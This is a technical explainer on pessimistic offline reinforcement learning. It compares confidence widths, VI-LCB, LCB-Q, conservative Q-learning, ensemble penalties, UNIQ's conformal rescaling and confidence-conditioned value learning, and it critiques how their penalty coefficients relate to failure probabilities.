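Hoeffding's formula allows for next-state values spread over the whole range from 0 to 10, although in many problems a single step changes the value much less. A Bernstein width depends mainly on the variance of r + γV(s′). If the standard deviation is 1 at every pair, the empirical Bernstein formula for off-policy evaluation, with δ/20 in place of δ, gives a width of 0.57 at V* with 400 transitions per pair, compared with 0.87 from Hoeffding's. Most of the 0.57 comes from the term that still contains the full range, and that term shrinks like 1/N. With 4,000 transitions per pair, the widths are 0.10 and 0.27, and the total deductions are 1.0 and 2.7. If the standard deviation were 5, the largest possible, the Bernstein width at 400 transitions would be 1.3, which is larger than Hoeffding's 0.87.

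A variance-based width also complicates the induction, because the algorithm has to compute the width from V̂. Raising the value of one good next state raises the average, but it also raises the variance and therefore the deduction. If the deduction grew faster than the average, replacing V̂ with the larger V* could lower the penalised backup, and the proof that Q̂ ≤ Q* would fail. Chen and colleagues avoid this by taking the larger of the variance term and the range term instead of adding them, so the variance term applies only when the variance is substantial. They show that for γ of at least 1/2, increasing V cannot lower the penalised backup, so the induction still works.

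The gain from using Bernstein widths instead of Hoeffding widths grows with the horizon. A state's value can be very uncertain one step ahead, but not at every step of a trajectory, because the total return is bounded. Chen and colleagues show that the average variance along the optimal policy's path is at most of order 1/(1 − γ), although the variance at a single state can be of order 1/(1 − γ)². When the algorithm reuses the whole log, the number of transitions needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴ with Hoeffding widths and like 1/(1 − γ)³ with Bernstein widths.

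### What the log has to cover

So far the results say only that the learned values are low enough, and an algorithm that returned 0 everywhere would satisfy them too. The main guarantee limits how much the learned policy can lose. Take any comparator policy π, for example an optimal one. The learned value of a state is at least Q̂ for any action that π might take there, and Q̂ is at least the true backup of V̂ minus 2b. The first b is the deduction, and the second covers the possibility that the average was too low. (The widths must now hold in both directions, which puts a 2 inside the logarithm.) Following π from the starting state and adding up these shortfalls gives

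V^π − V^π̂ ≤ 2 · (the expected discounted sum of the widths b along π's path).

The sum includes only the pairs that π visits. If each width on its path is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the learned policy is worse than π by at most 2 on a scale of 10, however little data the log has on other pairs. Chen and colleagues credit Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) and Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) with developing algorithms and guarantees of this kind. Earlier analyses typically required the log to cover all policies.

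Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain why the penalty matters so much. When a learner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, its loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if there is at least one good policy whose value the learner does not underestimate much. The second is the largest overestimate of any policy's value. Without a penalty, guaranteeing a small loss may require data on every policy, and they argue that real tasks come close to this worst case because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones. A full penalty removes the second term but doubles the uncertainty in the first.

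They also analyse partial penalties, which subtract a fraction α of the full width, and conclude that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1. Using a partial penalty is a sound way to reduce the loss, but it can leave the bound without any probability guarantee. In the worked example, half the Hoeffding width does not correspond to any δ below 1.

The guarantee also shows how pessimistic value iteration differs from imitation. Buckman and colleagues consider a log with a few expert trajectories and a large amount of random behaviour. With enough random data, a learner that imitates the whole log performs badly. The penalised learner still behaves much like the expert, because the random data does not increase the penalties on the expert's path.

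For an optimal comparator, let C be the coverage ratio defined earlier, which compares the optimal policy's visits with the log, now with later visits discounted. Chen and colleagues report that VI-LCB with Bernstein widths comes within ε of the optimal value, with high probability, from about

S · C / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

transitions, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of actions does not appear, and the algorithm does not need to know C. The log can even be too small to estimate the transition probabilities, of which there are S²A. Their analysis assumes independent transitions, though they cite an extension to a single long trajectory.

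A matching lower bound on the amount of data shows that the rate cannot be improved. If the log contains less data than a constant times the same expression, every method has at least a 25 per cent chance of missing the target on some problem with that coverage. Halving ε therefore takes 4 times as much data, and moving from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 takes 1,000 times as much. The rate describes scaling and is no guide to the sample size for a particular project, because the constant in the proof is at least 140 on the scale of the loss, or a factor of about 20,000 in the amount of data.

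If the log lacks a pair that the optimal policy visits, C is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of high-probability guarantees, Steier (2025) therefore regards coverage as the binding constraint in the offline setting, and advises practitioners to estimate coverage before they deploy a policy and to hold off if it is poor.

### Learning from one transition at a time

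VI-LCB estimates every transition probability and stores the result. LCB-Q, a pessimistic version of Q-learning, dispenses with this model and reads the log once, one transition at a time. After the nth transition from a pair (s, a), it updates

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γV(s′) − b_n ],

where the deduction b_n shrinks like 1/√n. The step size is η = (H + 1)/(H + n), where H is (4/(1 − γ)) · ln(SAT/δ), rounded up, and T is the number of transitions in the log. In the worked example H would be about 600. After the first update the step size exceeds 1/n, so early updates, which the algorithm made when V was still close to its starting value of 0, gradually lose their influence. LCB-Q then raises V(s) to the largest Q(s, a) if that is higher than the current V(s), and otherwise leaves it alone. It changes the policy in a state only when V rises there.

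Reading the log in order deals with the dependence that made the policy guarantee difficult for VI-LCB. The algorithm computes the V used in each update before it reads the new transition, so the update's error averages zero given everything earlier. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for such sequences, then applies. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, V stays at or below the value of the current policy throughout the pass through the log.

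The savings in memory cost data, as their summary of the known rates shows:

| Method | Transitions needed, up to constants and logarithms | Accuracy for which the rate holds |
|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB, Bernstein widths | SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) | Any ε |
| LCB-Q, Hoeffding widths | SC/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | Any ε |
| LCB-Q, Bernstein widths | SC/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | Small ε |
| LCB-Q, Bernstein widths and variance reduction | SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) | ε close to 0, after a large initial sample |

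At γ = 0.99, the first two rows differ by a factor of 10,000. Variance reduction eliminates this difference only when the dataset is already large.

### Low values and cautious policies

These optimality results leave room for rules other than pessimism, and they are compatible with the finding of Xiao and colleagues that cautious, neutral and optimistic rules have nearly the same worst case for a single decision. The lower bound that VI-LCB matches holds C fixed, and caution does best when C is small, meaning that the log covers the optimal actions well. Xiao and colleagues instead fix the trial counts and let any action be the best, including one that the log hardly contains. The case for pessimism in offline learning therefore depends on the belief that whoever produced the log often chose sensible actions.

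Another objection concerns what a pessimistic learner should be pessimistic about. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, distinguish two principles for a learner who has narrowed Q* down to a set of plausible functions. Policy-centred pessimism chooses the policy whose worst case over the set is best. Value-centred pessimism, which is common in methods that approximate Q*, chooses the function with the lowest optimal value at the start and then acts greedily on it. In their example there is one state with two actions, x and y, and two plausible functions:

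| | Value of x | Value of y | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Function 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Worst case for the action | 0.49 | 0 | |

The value-centred learner picks function 2, because 0.51 is below 1, and takes y. If function 1 is true, that learner loses 1. The policy-centred learner takes x, whose worst case is 0.49, and loses at most 0.02.

The example reproduces, in one state, the gap between a lower bound on Q* and a lower bound on the policy's value. 0.51 is a correct lower bound on the optimal value under both functions, but the accompanying policy may earn 0. Pessimistic value iteration avoids this mistake because it lowers each action's value separately, so it compares 0.49 with 0 and takes x. Its reported value is slightly lower, since no single plausible function gives x and y their worst values at the same time. The objection therefore applies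 to methods that select one whole value function from a confidence set, not to the tabular algorithm.

Liu and colleagues also show that good coverage is not enough when a restricted class of functions replaces the table. In their construction, one of two initial actions has an average reward higher by a small Δ and leads to a group of states B, while the other leads to a group A. Both groups have an optimal value of 1. The logged action achieves this value in B, but only an unlogged action does in A, where choosing the wrong unlogged action can lose 2. The learner must therefore reach B, but it cannot use the value functions in the class to tell the groups apart because they assign the same value to the states of A and B. It has to detect the difference Δ in the first reward or see the same intermediate state in two separate transitions. This takes on the order of 1/Δ² or √S transitions,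 whichever is smaller, and until then a guess loses about 0.5 on average.

The class in this construction contains only four functions, including Q* and the Bellman backup of every member. The log covers the optimal policy with C at most 2. A tabular method still succeeds under these conditions given enough data, but the amount it needs grows with S. A function class is meant to remove that dependence, and here it cannot. Liu and colleagues restore learnability by adding conditions, such as a clear gap between the best and second-best actions in every state. Without such a condition, a learner can narrow the value function to a few candidates and still not know which policy is safe to use.

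## Fixed penalties, and why their strength is not a probability

VI-LCB computes each deduction from the number of logged transitions from a state-action pair. When a learner knows such counts, each penalty coefficient corresponds to one δ. In the two-action example, subtracting c/√n from each average matches Hoeffding's bound if

δ = exp(−2c²).

With c = 0.75 this gives δ ≈ 0.32, the point at which the choice switches from A to B.

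Deep offline algorithms lack useful visit counts. A camera image or a list of joint angles almost never recurs exactly, so nearly every state-action pair in the log appears only once. In the ten-state example, the Hoeffding width for a pair with a single transition would be 17.3, although values run only from 0 to 10. A neural network can still estimate the value of a new pair from similar ones, but its output does not show how many observations support the estimate.

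Researchers have tried several substitutes. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) mentions deep-network versions of counting, Bayesian methods and bootstrapping, and adds that provably correct uncertainty estimates need very simple environments, typically with finitely many states or linear structure. Much current practice goes back to two other ideas from around 2020. Conservative Q-learning compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy, and ensemble methods measure how much several networks disagree. Designers tune a coefficient in each method for good returns.

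### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a penalty to the usual regression on Bellman targets. Let b(a|s) be the share of logged decisions in state s that chose action a, π the learned policy, and y(s, a) the estimated backup. In the basic version of Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses Q to minimise

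α · [ E_π Q(s, a) − E_b Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E_b [ (Q(s, a) − y(s, a))² ],

averaged over the logged states. E_π and E_b average over actions from π and from the log. The first part pushes down the values of actions that π favours and pushes up the values of logged actions, while the second part pulls Q towards its targets. The coefficient α sets the balance.

If Q is a table, the minimisation has an exact solution. The terms that contain a single entry Q(s, a) are α(π − b)Q + ½b(Q − y)². Setting their derivative to zero gives α(π − b) + b(Q − y) = 0, and therefore

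Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − α · ( π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 ).

In the two-action log, B accounts for 10 of the 410 trials. If π always takes B, the ratio for B is 41 and the deduction is 40α. With α = 0.01, the value of B falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The ratio for A is 0, so its value rises from 0.60 to 0.61.

CQL therefore does not give a lower bound for every action. What it bounds is the value of the policy in each logged state, V^π(s), because the average deduction under π is

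α · Σ π(π/b − 1) = α · Σ (π − b)²/b,

which cannot be negative. Kumar and colleagues prove that this average deduction outweighs the sampling error, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is above a certain threshold. A variant without the E_b Q term deducts απ/b from every action and bounds every Q-value, but its estimates are lower.

Evaluating each new policy fully before improving it would be slow, so the practical algorithm replaces π in the penalty with the action distribution that maximises expected Q plus entropy (a measure of randomness). That distribution is proportional to exp(Q), and the penalty's first term becomes log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), a smooth version of the maximum. The lower bound still holds if the policy changes slowly enough between updates.

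The threshold for α does depend on δ, so in principle α has a probabilistic meaning. It is proportional to

C / ( (1 − γ) · √n · Σ (π − b)²/b ),

where C grows as δ shrinks and n is the count for the state. The theorem takes the worst case over all logged states, so an α that is just large enough in one state is larger than necessary in others. The threshold also becomes infinite as π approaches b in any state, because the deduction there vanishes while the sampling error remains. Kumar and colleagues do not set α from this formula in their experiments. They adjust it automatically during training on continuous-control tasks and use fixed constants on games.

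A fixed α also corresponds to different confidence levels as the log grows. If the two-action log contained 100 times as many trials of each action, the ratio for B would still be 41 and CQL would still deduct 0.40. By Hoeffding's inequality, a deduction of 0.40 corresponds to δ ≈ 0.04 with 10 trials and δ ≈ 10⁻¹³⁹ with 1,000. To keep δ constant, the learner would have to reduce α in proportion to 1/√n.

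CQL became popular because it learned good policies. On a mixture of random and expert data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it scored 110.5 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 11.1. Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted values with actual discounted returns on three other Hopper datasets. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43, and those of the variant that bounds the value of every action were too low by 23 to 157. This supports the claim that CQL underestimates values, but one average per dataset doesn't measure how often a bound fails. The proofs cover tables, linear functions and a limited class of neural networks, and Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis for deep networks to future work.

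### Ensemble penalties

An ensemble consists of K networks that learn the same Q-function from different random initial weights. If the data determine a value well, the networks should agree on it, and if not, their estimates should scatter. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to turn the scatter into a penalty. PBRL, short for pessimistic bootstrapping, uses

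mean − β · standard deviation

of the networks' estimates. Other methods, such as SAC-N, use the lowest estimate.

Taking the minimum across networks is closely related to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. If the estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected minimum would be about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with 2 networks, 1.6 with 10 and 2.3 with 50. The number of networks therefore acts as a penalty coefficient. Nguyen and colleagues choose this number by random search between 2 and 20, which amounts to searching over coefficients from 0.6 to 1.9.

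The minimum would have an exact failure probability if the true value were equally likely to take any rank among itself and the K estimates. The true value would then be the lowest, and the bound would fail, with probability 1/(K + 1), so 19 networks would give a 95 per cent lower bound. Real ensembles can be far from meeting this condition. In the Hopper comparison by Kumar and colleagues, the minimum over 20 networks exceeded the true value by between 2,470 and 885,000.

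The condition fails because the networks usually learn from the same log with the same architecture, so they are not independent measurements of the true value. If 20 tables learn from the two-action log, all of them estimate action B's value as 0.80. The spread is zero and the minimum is 0.80, although ten trials leave B's value very uncertain. Disagreement within an ensemble also doesn't reveal an approximation error that all its members share. In the earlier example where the function class forced two states to have the same value, all members would agree on a policy value of 0.8 when the true one was 0.4.

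Ghasemipour and colleagues derive a formula for the spread among extremely wide networks trained on the same log. The spread depends on the initial weights and on how similarly the network treats different state-action pairs, but not on the rewards, so noisy and constant rewards give the same penalty. In the linear version of the formula, doubling the standard deviation of the initial weights doubles the penalty even if the data stay the same. Training each network on its own resample of the log would make the spread respond to reward noise, but it would still depend on the architecture and training procedure.

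A single coefficient can then correspond to very different probabilities in different states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in the two-action example, and the ensemble's spread at a state is k/√n, where k depends on how the network generalises there. With a coefficient of 1.5, the deduction is 0.75/√n if k = 0.5, which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.32. The same coefficient gives δ ≈ 0.01 if k = 1 and δ ≈ 0.75 if k = 0.25. The learner observes only the spread, so it cannot distinguish these states.

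### Shared and independent targets

The way an ensemble computes its Bellman targets can reverse the sign of the penalty. With independent targets, network i learns from r + γQᵢ(s′, π(s′)), which uses its own estimate of the next state's value, and the algorithm subtracts the spread only when it uses the resulting values to improve the policy. With shared targets, all networks learn from r + γ(mean − spread). Shared targets seem more cautious because they include the penalty in every backup, and Ghasemipour and colleagues found them to be more common.

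The two methods perform the same operations in a different order. With independent targets, the algorithm passes each network's deviation from the mean through the backups separately, then takes the standard deviation of the results, which cannot be negative. With shared targets, it takes the standard deviations first and passes those through the backups, so the total penalty can be negative. This is because the backups combine values from different pairs with weights that reflect how the network generalises, and some weights can be negative, since raising a network's output at one pair may lower it at another. Suppose the total penalty at a pair is its own spread minus 0.3 times the spread at a second pair. If the spreads are 0.1 and 1.0, the total is −0.2, and subtracting it raises the value by 0.2.

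Ghasemipour and colleagues checked that this can happen outside the theory of very wide networks by simulating linear models on random logs of 25 transitions, with 30-dimensional states and actions. In 221 of 1,000 runs, shared targets turned the penalty into a bonus for at least one state-action pair. The test is hard because it has so little data in so many dimensions, so this frequency is a poor guide to how often the problem would occur with realistic logs.

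In their benchmarks, the choice between independent and shared targets mattered, at least on difficult tasks. In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only near the goal. With 64 networks and independent targets, their algorithm scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two large-maze datasets, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method. Versions with shared targets failed completely. On simpler locomotion tasks, four networks with a shared minimum did as well as four with independent targets, but with 64 networks the shared minimum got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

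Independent targets guarantee that the penalty lowers the learned values, but not that it lowers them by the right amount. The best coefficients on the mazes were 4 or 8 standard deviations, depending on the dataset and the number of networks. For a normal distribution, 4 standard deviations would mean δ ≈ 0.00003, and 8 would mean about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Crossing a maze is unlikely to require such certainty. More likely, the spread understates the real error and the tuned coefficient makes up for it. Most of the best settings also included a small CQL-style penalty, which makes either coefficient harder to interpret.

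### Cheaper ensembles and uncertainty sets

Training K separate networks takes K times as much computation as training one. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this by having all members share one weight matrix per layer, which each member rescales with two vectors of its own. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten members need about 71,000 weights instead of 655,000. Their method took 17.8 seconds per training epoch and had an average score of 83.6 over 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 103 seconds and 74.4 for PBRL.

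These results provide little evidence about calibration. The method uses a shared minimum as its target, and the tests cover only three simulated robots from the simpler group of tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues had already found several ensembles that need little compute to be competitive on such tasks, but the same designs failed on the mazes with most settings. Ensemble members that share nearly all their weights presumably make more of the same errors.

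*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) changes the shape of the penalty. Its method constructs a set of plausible Q-vectors for each state, with one entry per action, and the backup uses the vector that is worst for the current policy. If the set is a box that lets each action's value vary separately over the range of the ensemble, the method reduces to the ensemble minimum. Other shapes account for how the values of different actions vary together.

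The earlier example with two plausible value functions shows the difference. Actions x and y are worth 1 and 0 under function 1, and 0.49 and 0.51 under function 2. A policy that picks each action half the time earns 0.5 under either function. The box combines the worst value of x with the worst value of y and gives 0.245. The convex hull, which contains only mixtures of the two functions, gives the correct 0.5.

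Chenreddy and Delage mainly use an ellipsoid that covers 90 per cent of the Q-vectors sampled from the model. This is a share of the model's own samples, not the probability that the ellipsoid contains the true values. They chose 90 per cent because it gave better returns than 100 per cent in small tabular tasks. On RiverSwim with the smallest logs, the 90 per cent ellipsoid scored 60, the 100 per cent ellipsoid scored 55, and the ensemble minimum scored 47.

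Even if the model's distribution were correct, the confidence level for a single action would be higher than 90 per cent. In a version that needs only one network, the Q-vectors have a normal distribution and a chi-squared quantile sets the size of the ellipsoid. For a policy that always takes the same action, the worst case is 2.15 standard deviations below the mean when there are two actions and 2.79 when there are four, so the bound for that action fails with probability 0.016 and 0.003 respectively.

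The spread also depends on design choices. All sampled Q-vectors are fitted to a common target, and Chenreddy and Delage note that, without further measures, the best fit has no spread. Early stopping, a fixed random network or artificial noise in the targets can prevent this collapse, but the designer then decides how much spread remains. The approach helps when data are scarce: with 1,000 transitions from LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the ellipsoid scored 97 and the ensemble minimum 69. Finite-sample guarantees are still future work.

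### Conformal rescaling in UNIQ

A natural response to arbitrary spreads is to calibrate them on data that the networks have not seen. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, does this with split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside 20 per cent of the log as a calibration set and train the networks on the rest.
2. For each held-out transition, compute the absolute Bellman residual |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|, where V is the ensemble's mean state value.
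3. Let q̂ be the residual with rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, among the n held-out residuals in increasing order. With 99 transitions, it is the 90th smallest.

The residual of a new transition from the same source is at most q̂ with probability at least 0.9, by the same rank argument as for conformal intervals on returns. This holds no matter how poor the networks are, as long as the calibration set did not influence training. UNIQ meets this condition only approximately, because it recomputes q̂ every 5,000 steps from the same held-out transitions, and each q̂ affects later training.

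The guarantee concerns residuals, and a small residual does not imply an accurate value. If V is too high by the same amount h in every state, the signed residual changes by only (1 − γ)h. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 50 changes it by 0.5. Conversely, a random reward can produce a large residual even where the value is exactly right, so q̂ mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. The 90 per cent is also an average over the log, so all the failures may occur in one rarely visited region. The guarantee does not cover actions that the learned policy takes but the behaviour policy did not.

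UNIQ divides the ensemble's spread σ(s) by q̂ to get a normalised uncertainty u(s). Upadhyay proposes that u(s) exceeds 1 with probability at most 0.1 for states from the log, but the proof does not establish this. It relies on the argument that spread and residuals are both small in well-covered states and large in others, which does not show that one bounds the other. Elsewhere, the paper describes q̂ only as a common scale factor and says there is no guarantee for each state.

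The normalised uncertainty then sets the level of an expectile, a kind of weighted average that UNIQ takes from implicit Q-learning (IQL). The value of a state is an expectile of the Q-values of logged actions. At a level of 0.5 this is their mean, and as the level rises towards 1 it approaches the highest Q-value. UNIQ uses a lower level where u(s) is high. It also subtracts κσ(s′) from the next state's value in each backup. This deduction uses the raw spread, so the conformal step does not calibrate the coefficient κ.

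Upadhyay tried four values of κ on four tasks, with one random seed:

| κ | Walker2d-medium | Hopper-medium-replay | Hopper-medium | HalfCheetah-medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 58.1 | 45.4 | 44.7 |
| 0.5 | 77.4 | 47.5 | 47.7 | 45.4 |
| 1.0 | 77.4 | 13.7 | 54.9 | 45.8 |
| 2.0 | 69.8 | 16.7 | 50.1 | 44.5 |

Setting κ to 1.0 lowers the score by about 5 points on Walker2d-medium and 44 on Hopper-medium-replay. Upadhyay uses these two tasks to argue that no single κ is best everywhere, but 0 is the best value for both. The evidence that tasks favor different values comes from Hopper-medium, where 1.0 beats 0 by 9.5 points, and it is weak because it rests on one seed. Another run with κ = 0 and apparently the same settings scored 74.7 on Walker2d-medium instead of 82.5, so differences of about 8 points can arise without any change in κ. The 44-point drop on Hopper-medium-replay is much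 too large to dismiss as variation of this kind.

The test of the conformal step is less informative than it appears. On Hopper-medium-replay, Upadhyay compares a score of 16.1 without the step to 59.3 for the full method, but the run without it used κ = 1.0 and the full method used κ = 0. At κ = 1.0, the version with the conformal step scored 13.7. On the other three tasks, the version with the step scored 1 to 7 points higher than the version without it at the same κ, again with one seed.

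In the main results, averaged over nine tasks and three seeds, UNIQ scores 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, 78.3 for CQL and 92.9 for EDAC, an ensemble method that encourages disagreement among its networks. UNIQ uses κ = 0 on two of the tasks and 0.5 on the other seven. Upadhyay reports choosing κ from validation returns on held-out data, without new interaction. But held-out data contain the rewards of the behaviour policy, so using them to rank new policies is an off-policy evaluation problem. Each candidate κ also needs its own training run, because the deduction enters every backup and changes all the values learned afterwards.

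## Learning one value function for all confidence levels

UNIQ, like CQL and most ensemble penalties, requires a new training run for each new degree of caution. Hong and colleagues avoid this by making the failure probability δ an input. Their method, confidence-conditioned value learning (CCVL), trains a single function Q(s, a, δ) on many values of δ at once. They designed it for problems with a small set of possible actions, such as video games.

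### What the definition asks for

Hong and colleagues define a confidence-conditioned value function by

Q(s, a, δ) = sup { q : Pr[ Q*(s, a) ≥ q ] ≥ 1 − δ },

where sup means, in effect, the largest such q, and the probability comes from the random sampling of the dataset. Without the supremum, a function could return the same very low number at every δ and still satisfy the inequality.

Q*(s, a) does not vary with the dataset. If q is a plain number, the probability in the definition is therefore 1 when q is at most Q* and 0 otherwise, so the largest admissible q is Q* itself at every δ. For δ to matter, q has to be a rule that computes a number from the dataset. There is generally no best rule, since one may give higher bounds than another on some datasets and lower bounds on others. The paper's theorems concern only validity, meaning that the learned value lies below Q* often enough. They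 do not show that it is the highest value with this property.

The gap is largest at high δ. The average of ten trials exceeds the true mean in roughly half of all logs, so a bound that failed with probability 0.9 would usually lie above the average. For action B in the two-action log, Hoeffding's formula at δ = 0.9 gives 0.727, which is still below the average of 0.80. CCVL subtracts widths of the same form, which shrink towards zero as δ approaches 1 but never become negative, so the subtraction never raises a value estimate.

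The definition works as written if Q* is uncertain, as in a Bayesian analysis. Q(s, a, δ) is then the δ-quantile of the distribution over possible values given the log. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learns such quantiles for the value of a policy. It repeatedly draws a transition model from the posterior and adjusts one estimate per quantile. CCVL, by contrast, uses no prior.

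### A backup with two inner levels

An estimated backup can be too high for two reasons: the average over logged transitions is noisy, and the value of the next state is itself an estimate. Hong and colleagues give each source of error its own level. The level δ₁ sets the deduction for sampling noise, and δ₂ is the level at which the backup reads the next state's value. The target for Q̂(s, a, δ) is

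max over δ₁, δ₂ ≤ δ of [ B̂Q̂(s, a, δ₂) − α · sqrt( ln(1/δ₁) / max{n(s, a), 1} ) ].

Here n(s, a) is the number of logged transitions from the pair, and B̂Q̂(s, a, δ₂) is the average of r + γ · max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′, δ₂) over those transitions. The learner fits Q̂ to the target by least squares and repeats. The formula in the paper's main text lacks the outer brackets, which would turn the deduction into an addition, but the proof in the appendix has the intended sign. The coefficient α remains, but it is now used to match the scale of the values instead of setting the degree of caution. A corresponding backup, with a minimum and an added width, gives upper bounds, which Hong and colleagues use to guide exploration when training continues online.

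They argue that the maximum makes each bound at least as tight as the one from setting δ₁ = δ₂ = δ. In a table it is never any tighter, as an induction that the paper does not contain shows. Suppose that after some round Q̂ does not fall as δ rises, which is true of a starting table of zeros. Then B̂Q̂(s, a, δ₂) is highest at δ₂ = δ, and the deduction is smallest at δ₁ = δ. The maximum therefore equals

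B̂Q̂(s, a, δ) − α · sqrt( ln(1/δ) / max{n(s, a), 1} ),

which again does not fall as δ rises, so the argument repeats at the next round. Exact CCVL thus gives the same values as a separate run of pessimistic value iteration for each δ with the same width. Its possible advantages come from putting all the levels into one network.

If δ ≤ δ′, then Q̂(s, a, δ) is no higher than Q̂(s, a, δ′), because every choice of inner levels allowed at δ is also allowed at δ′. Lemma 6.1 of the paper has a strict inequality instead, which cannot hold when δ = δ′ and which the proof does not establish. The proof covers only exact solutions of the count-based backup, so a trained network may violate the ordering.

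### Does the bound fail with probability at most δ?

Theorem 6.1 is the main guarantee, and it applies only to the tabular case. For any δ between 0 and 1, if α is large enough, the count-based backup gives values that satisfy Q̂(s, a, δ) ≤ Q*(s, a) for all states and actions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Direct checks of the proof found three problems even in the tabular case.

The proof applies an inequality that holds for any function fixed in advance to the learned Q̂, which depends on the same logged data, so the inequality may not hold for it. The proof can be repaired by applying the inequality only to V*, as in the proof for pessimistic value iteration. Even then, the theorem bounds Q* and not the return of the policy that acts on Q̂.

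The same inequality covers one state-action pair at a time, whereas the theorem covers all of them. A union bound over S states and A actions requires ln(SA/δ) in the width, but CCVL's width contains a constant times ln(1/δ). For 1,000 pairs, the constant would have to be at least:

| δ | ln(1/δ) | ln(1,000/δ) | Constant needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 11.51 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 9.90 | 3.3 |
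| 0.5 | 0.69 | 7.60 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 7.01 | 67 |

The theorem permits a different α for each δ, but the algorithm uses one α for all levels. An α that is large enough at δ = 0.9 makes the width at δ = 0.05 about 4.5 times as large as it needs to be, and no finite α is large enough for every δ up to 1. The simplest fix is to put ln(SA/δ) into the width. With 1,000 state-action pairs, the width then shrinks by only 16 per cent between δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, compared with 81 per cent under the original formula.

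Pairs that are missing from the log cause the third problem. The theorem covers them although the inequality excludes them, and max{n, 1} treats them as if they had appeared once. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so values run from 0 to 10 and Hoeffding's inequality gives α = 10/√2. The deduction for an unseen pair spans the whole range only for δ below about 0.135. It is 12.2 at δ = 0.05 but only 2.3 at δ = 0.9. If the pair is worth 0 and the learner's estimate is 5, the claimed lower bound at δ = 0.9 is 2.7, which is above the true value. This error recurs in every log that lacks the pair, because it does not come from chance in the sampling of rewards.

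If the value function is stored in a table, starting every entry at the lowest possible value makes the bound safe, because the least-squares loss contains only logged transitions and unseen state-action pairs keep their starting values. This remedy doesn't work for a neural network, which has no separate entry for an unseen pair.

### Penalising actions instead of counting them

The count-based backup needs n(s, a), which is hard to estimate for images. Hong and colleagues tried an estimator based on a network's features and found that it could not reliably separate logged actions from unlogged ones in the same state. Estimates of n(s), the number of visits to a state whatever the action, worked better. They therefore replaced the explicit deduction with a CQL-style penalty that needs only n(s). For each δ, the learner chooses Q to minimise the largest value, over δ₁, δ₂ ≤ δ and over policies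 π, of

α · sqrt( ln(1/δ₁) / max{n(s), 1} ) · [ E_π Q(s, a, δ) − E_b Q(s, a, δ) ] + ½ · E_b [ (Q(s, a, δ) − B̂Q̂(s, a, δ₂))² ] + R(π),

averaged over the logged states. As before, b is the behaviour policy, and R(π) is a regulariser, typically the entropy of π. Unlike the fixed coefficient of CQL, the weight on the penalty falls as data accumulate. With 100 times as many visits to a state and the same mix of actions, the deductions shrink tenfold.

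If δ₁, δ₂ and π are held fixed, the solution in a table has the same form as CQL's:

Q(s, a, δ) = B̂Q̂(s, a, δ₂) − α · sqrt( ln(1/δ₁) / n(s) ) · ( π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 ).

As in CQL, the values of some actions rise, so the guarantee is weaker. By Theorem 6.2, if α is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest learned value, V̂(s, δ) = max over a of Q̂(s, a, δ), is at most V*(s) in all states. The proof only needs the deduction to cover the sampling error at the action with the highest learned value. Hong and colleagues reason that the deduction there cannot be negative, because π maximises the learned values and so takes this action at least as often as b did. But if b always took this action, the deduction is zero for every α and cannot cover the sampling error.

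The entropy term weakens this reasoning further. It spreads π over the actions, so π may take the best action less often than the log did. In the two-action log, 98 per cent of the trials are of action A. With a penalty weight of 0.02 and π proportional to exp(Q), as in practical CQL, the learned values are 0.609 for A and 0.444 for B, and π takes A only 54 per cent of the time. The state's value is therefore 0.609, which is above A's average reward of 0.600. If A is the better action, a "lower bound" above its average will exceed V* in more than half of all logs. A proof for the version with entropy would need an extra condition to exclude such cases.

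### The network and its training loop

CCVL's network follows the implicit quantile network (IQN), which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018 to learn the distribution of returns. The network takes a level between 0 and 1 as an extra input, converts it into a vector of features and multiplies the state's features by that vector. One set of weights can then produce a value for every action at any level.

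CCVL uses IQN's architecture but not its loss. To learn the fifth percentile, IQN penalises an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so training on the data moves the output towards that percentile. CCVL uses squared errors, and δ affects the result only through the formula for the penalty. If α or the visit counts are wrong, the actual confidence level may not match the one δ specifies, and training does not correct the mismatch.

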